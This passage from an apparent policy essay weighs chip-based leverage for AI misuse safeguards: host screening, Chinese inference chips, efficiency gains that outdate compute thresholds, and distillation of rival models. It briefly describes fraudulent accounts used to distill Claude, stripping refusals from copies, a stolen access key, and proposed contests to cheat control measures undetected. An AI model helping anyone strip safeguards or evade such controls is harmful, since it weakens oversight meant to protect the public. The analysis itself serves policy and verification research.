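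Even for large attacks, the leverage may shrink quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year, though his estimates vary widely. At that rate, the $460,000 attack would cost about $6,300 a year later.

### Conditions on companies that host open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host instead of running their own copies. A government could require these hosts, which handle every request themselves, to screen for biological and cyber misuse, check who their customers are and investigate suspicious use. A host needs chips every day to stay in business, so its landlord or chip supplier could enforce these rules by threatening to cut it off.

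Some hosts asked very little of their customers in 2025. Fireworks AI, which specialises in open-weight models, said in its documentation that it didn't log or store prompts to those models, or their answers, unless the customer agreed. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, accepted payment in cryptocurrency. Amazon's Bedrock, which offers both open-weight and closed models, did have the automatic screening described earlier. These terms may have changed since.

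*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that the technical basis for 15 is already in commercial use. However, none of the 20 is adequate against a host that wants to cheat and has a state's resources.

Customer checks are also harder for hosts than for companies that rent out training clusters. A training customer is usually a large firm with a long contract, whereas a host receives huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of misuse. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 30 million tokens for one ordinary software-engineering task, so a programmer's usage can look much like a hacker's. Hosts would therefore have to screen every request, and could reserve strict identity checks for heavy users and people who want advanced cyber functions.

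Even a well-checked customer can have its account stolen. METR (2026) reported that an intruder got hold of one of its access keys and ran up about $600,000 of AI model usage over three weeks before anyone there noticed. METR regularly runs very large tests, so heavy use and strange error messages didn't stand out. At Opus 4.6's price, the same money would pay for about 7,000 attempts at the simulated company network. An identity check would have shown only that the account belonged to a respectable safety organisation.

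The condition should also cover how evaluators test the models. A certificate for a hosted model could include the largest token budget used in its evaluation, and the host could limit each task to that amount. A customer might still split a task among several accounts or hosts, so the limit would work better if hosts shared warnings about suspicious customers.

### Private servers and Chinese chips

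An attacker can avoid these checks by running a private copy of the model. At an assumed price of $6 per chip-hour, renting eight chips for ten hours costs $480. A rule for companies that host models for others wouldn't apply, because the attacker serves no outside users. A government could require identity checks on everyone who rents a server of that size, but this would burden many ordinary businesses and miss anyone who owns the hardware.

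Hosts can also use chips that the US doesn't control. In August 2026, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) said it was serving its new open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It claimed that the cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Zhipu wouldn't say who made the chips.

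Zhipu first offered the model anonymously to foreign users through OpenRouter and another overseas platform, where it handled 62 trillion tokens, all on Chinese chips. An attack using 100 million tokens would have been about 1/620,000 of that traffic.

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek made it easier for others to do the same by publishing DeepInfer, its software for running models on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips as well as on Nvidia's. DeepSeek claims the software already carries large-scale user traffic for its V4.1-Flash model (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Global Times). The public version supports only that model and processes work offline, so another company would have to adapt it before offering a live service.

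These claims are more plausible than similar ones about training, because a service can run many separate copies of a model and doesn't need to coordinate thousands of chips on one job. If these claims are accurate, the US can't use chip supply to make such a host screen its users. It could still forbid American marketplaces such as OpenRouter from passing requests to hosts without safeguards, but customers could go to the Chinese host directly.

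## How long would the leverage last, and what would using it cost?

The model condition applies above 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. A threshold that covers every dangerous model this year could miss most of them a few years later.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations today to train a model that can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. If better methods divide that amount by 3 each year, a developer will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. If they divide it by 6 each year, the developer will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴. Neither run would need a certificate, and the smaller one would also be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

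Nobody knows *g* precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one from a 2024 study of 231 language models. In that study, the compute needed to reach a given performance in pre-training halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure in three steps:

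1. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models.
2. They compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. On average, the score rose by 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).
3. They estimated how much frontier models improved beyond what their extra compute explained, which was about 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e*^1.77 is about 6.

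The result depends heavily on the second step. Using only LLaMA 2 gives a *g* of about 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The Institute for Progress puts *g* at 10 or more, but its measure also includes better data, post-training, longer reasoning and the software around a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies these figures to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, or about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

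| Estimate | *g* | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4,400 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| Institute for Progress | At least 10 | At most 10²⁴ | At most 320 |
| Top of Barnett's range | 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

If the trend continued, a single eight-chip server could eventually train the same model in 90 days. Servers would reach that point after about seven and a half years if *g* is 3, or four and a half if *g* is 6.

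Algorithmic progress may be slower for developers with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain at larger scales came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

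If efficiency gains depend on scale in this way, someone with 900 chips can't count on the same *g* as OpenAI. But the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. The study also covers pre-training, so its results may not apply to newer post-training methods.

### Do the most dangerous abilities still appear at the frontier?

A fixed compute threshold can still cover the first model with a new ability. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so that model will probably be trained with well over 10²⁶ operations.

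A smaller model can't always match a larger one by reasoning for longer. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token.

But the threshold gives regulators only a limited time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a careless developer can afford only 10²⁵. That developer would catch up after about 3.6 years if *g* is 3, or 2.2 years if it is 6. Open-weight developers have recently caught up within months.

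That head start helps if people use it to prepare. The Institute for Progress estimated in August 2026 that models as capable as Claude Mythos would be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of the year. It said this left about four months to strengthen defences against cyberattacks that such models could assist.

A government could try to extend the head start by slowing efficiency research. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on AI research. That seems far too drastic for a misuse rule, because it would restrict ordinary scientific work with many harmless uses. Lowering the threshold would be less drastic, but the condition would then cover many more developers.

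### Copying ability through distillation

A developer can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes of 2026 are about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

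Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion. Training a model with 40 billion active weights on that many tokens would take about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of GLM-5's pre-training. That is below even the 10²² operations at which MIRI's proposed international agreement would start monitoring training runs. The developer would still need a capable model to start from.

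OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said Chinese companies were getting around its access restrictions by sending requests through third-party services. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

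China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the US used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics point out that American developers have been accused of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

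It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. The Institute for Progress says that countering distillation could add about seven months to an American lead of about eight, but this figure comes from US industry. Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, so it has an interest in how governments respond to its accusations.

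Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. A developer can remove refusals from the copy's training data. But a classifier that blocks the original model's answers about pathogens also keeps those answers out of that data. Like data filtering, this would protect less against cyber misuse.

Controlling compute still helps a little. The Institute for Progress argues that small models benefit less from distilling large ones, so limiting the size of Chinese models also limits what they can copy. It also wants competition law to let American companies warn each other about suspicious accounts. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations from legitimate accounts, which identity checks at sign-up wouldn't prevent.

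### Do restrictions push China to build its own chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US chip controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. If he is right, restrictions gradually destroy their own leverage, because a developer that switches to Huawei no longer needs American chips. Huang had a lot of sales at stake, but some US officials argued similarly. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China some of Nvidia's less powerful chips as a way to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

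Some evidence for this view comes from AscendGYM, a benchmark that Chinese researchers built to help AI write faster low-level programs for Huawei chips. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who describes it in *Import AI 482*, links the work to export controls. Poor software has been one of the main weaknesses of Chinese chips, so tools like this could make them a better substitute.

Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. In 2015, seven years before the US introduced its broad controls on advanced chips, China's "Made in China 2025" plan called for much greater self-sufficiency. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 in 2026, Beijing in effect blocked them. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing had by then learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

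Anthropic argues that the US and its allies already have a strong lead and mostly need to avoid helping China catch up. The Institute for Progress says controls on chipmaking equipment have given the US a 50–100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. But it estimates that the US can use only about ten times as much compute as China, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips.

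Much of the disagreement comes from treating finished chips and chipmaking machines alike. Refusing to sell China finished chips gives Huawei more customers, but without the machines it can make fewer chips for them. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow Huawei's growth, but it would also immediately give Chinese developers more computing power. Huang's objection is fairly strong against a ban on chips and much weaker against controls on equipment. Since Chinese-designed chips will probably provide only 1–4% of the world's AI computing power through 2029, the controls still seem to be prolonging the leverage.

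Under a safeguard condition, unlike a ban, any developer that met the standard could have the chips. Beijing would still dislike depending on a supply that Washington could stop. But it would have less reason to object to a published standard that also applied to American developers.

### Power for a few firms and one government

A safeguard condition would make the large cloud companies gatekeepers, and they already have a great deal of power. The government would gain even more power, since it could stop any developer that needed a certificate.

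Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the US administration has told developers it wants to be involved in security decisions, and that they have accepted this although no law requires them to. Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifier in repeated negotiations before the government accepted the release of Fable 5. Leicht fears that a government with control of chips and software could use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's AI development and make its own control permanent.

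A safeguard condition would carry a real risk of political abuse. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. An administration could threaten to withdraw the certificate of a developer whose chatbot criticised the president, and claim that the developer's classifier was inadequate.

Foreign customers have similar worries. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft said it hadn't stopped providing services to the court, but the report added to European concerns about relying on American cloud companies.

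Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI whatever happens, so he wants that control shared between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise say that any new regulatory system should be unlikely to concentrate power in a few companies.

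The model condition includes some protections of this kind, such as a published standard, independent evaluators and limits on emergency orders. It is better than informal pressure, which gives a developer no formal decision to challenge. Cloud companies can already refuse customers for their own reasons, and a law could limit that power. But these protections would be much less effective against a government that ignored the courts or chose evaluators for their loyalty.

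### Small developers and more surveillance

Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would make the condition more expensive for small developers. If *g* is 6, the training trigger would have to fall from about 32,000 H100s to about 890 within two years. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the lower threshold would cost $3.8 million, compared with $138 million at the original one. A safety evaluation costing $500,000 would add less than half a per cent to the cost of the larger run, but about 13% to the cost of the smaller one.

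Cloud providers would also have to collect records on many more customers. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argued in 2023 that the falling cost of training made a compute threshold too hard to set. It preferred checking cloud companies' customer lists against government blacklists, however little compute a customer used. This would avoid the moving threshold, but it would mean checking everyone who rented an AI chip. It would also miss Cedar, which isn't on any blacklist.

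Interconnected also warned that such rules would strengthen the largest cloud companies, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting the idea. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to use the cloud instead, since a few large data centres are easier to track. Small developers could then come to depend on companies that sell competing models.

Cloud companies already handle complicated compliance work for banks, and could do the same for start-ups that can't afford to do it themselves. A government could also pay for small developers' evaluations, or exempt models that showed no dangerous abilities in a quick test. These measures would reduce the financial burden but not the amount of information that companies and regulators hold about customers.

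### Other uses for the same leverage

The US government also uses its control of chips to get money and trade concessions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25%. The government could also ask for safeguards, but each extra demand gives the buyer another reason to refuse. China can make demands too, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, which many industries need.

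Some researchers would rather use this leverage to limit the pace of AI development. Barnett says slowing AI development or steering it towards certain safety techniques would require largely the same infrastructure as halting it. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published 23 recommendations for managing the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Under these, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work, societal defences and useful applications if that research crossed an agreed danger threshold.

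Six of the recommendations are about verification. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would develop ways to check how data centres use their chips. The consortium would arrange test hardware, prize competitions and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Government research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared foreign data centres. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification.

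Other recommendations aim to increase American leverage by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, restricting China's access to American chips and tracking who buys them. The Institute for Progress thinks these controls could give the US well over 100 times China's computing power. Combined with measures against distillation, they might extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. The US could then take more precautions and negotiate from a stronger position. The Institute also recommends using the AI dialogue with China to develop shared risk guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 468* that the recommendations would give countries, especially the US, more options as AI becomes more powerful.

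Work on verification would also help enforce a safeguard condition. In one of the proposed competitions, teams would try to cheat undetected on mock agreements, such as a ban on using models for research that makes viruses more dangerous, or a requirement to run a particular control measure. The Institute for Progress adds that enforcement inside the US may need no new technology, since the government can threaten legal action. A condition on American developers therefore wouldn't have to wait for the consortium.

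Policy towards China is harder to reconcile with a safeguard condition. Under the condition, Washington would supply chips in return for safeguards, but the Institute for Progress wants to withhold those same chips to increase the American lead. Washington might also use most of its bargaining power on an agreement to slow AI research, and have little left to negotiate better misuse safeguards. Slower research could make those safeguards more important, because companies would use more of their chips to serve customers.

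But a misuse agreement may need less bargaining power. Each government has its own reasons to fear a pathogen made by terrorists or an attack on its power grid, and neither would have to accept slower AI development to reduce those risks.
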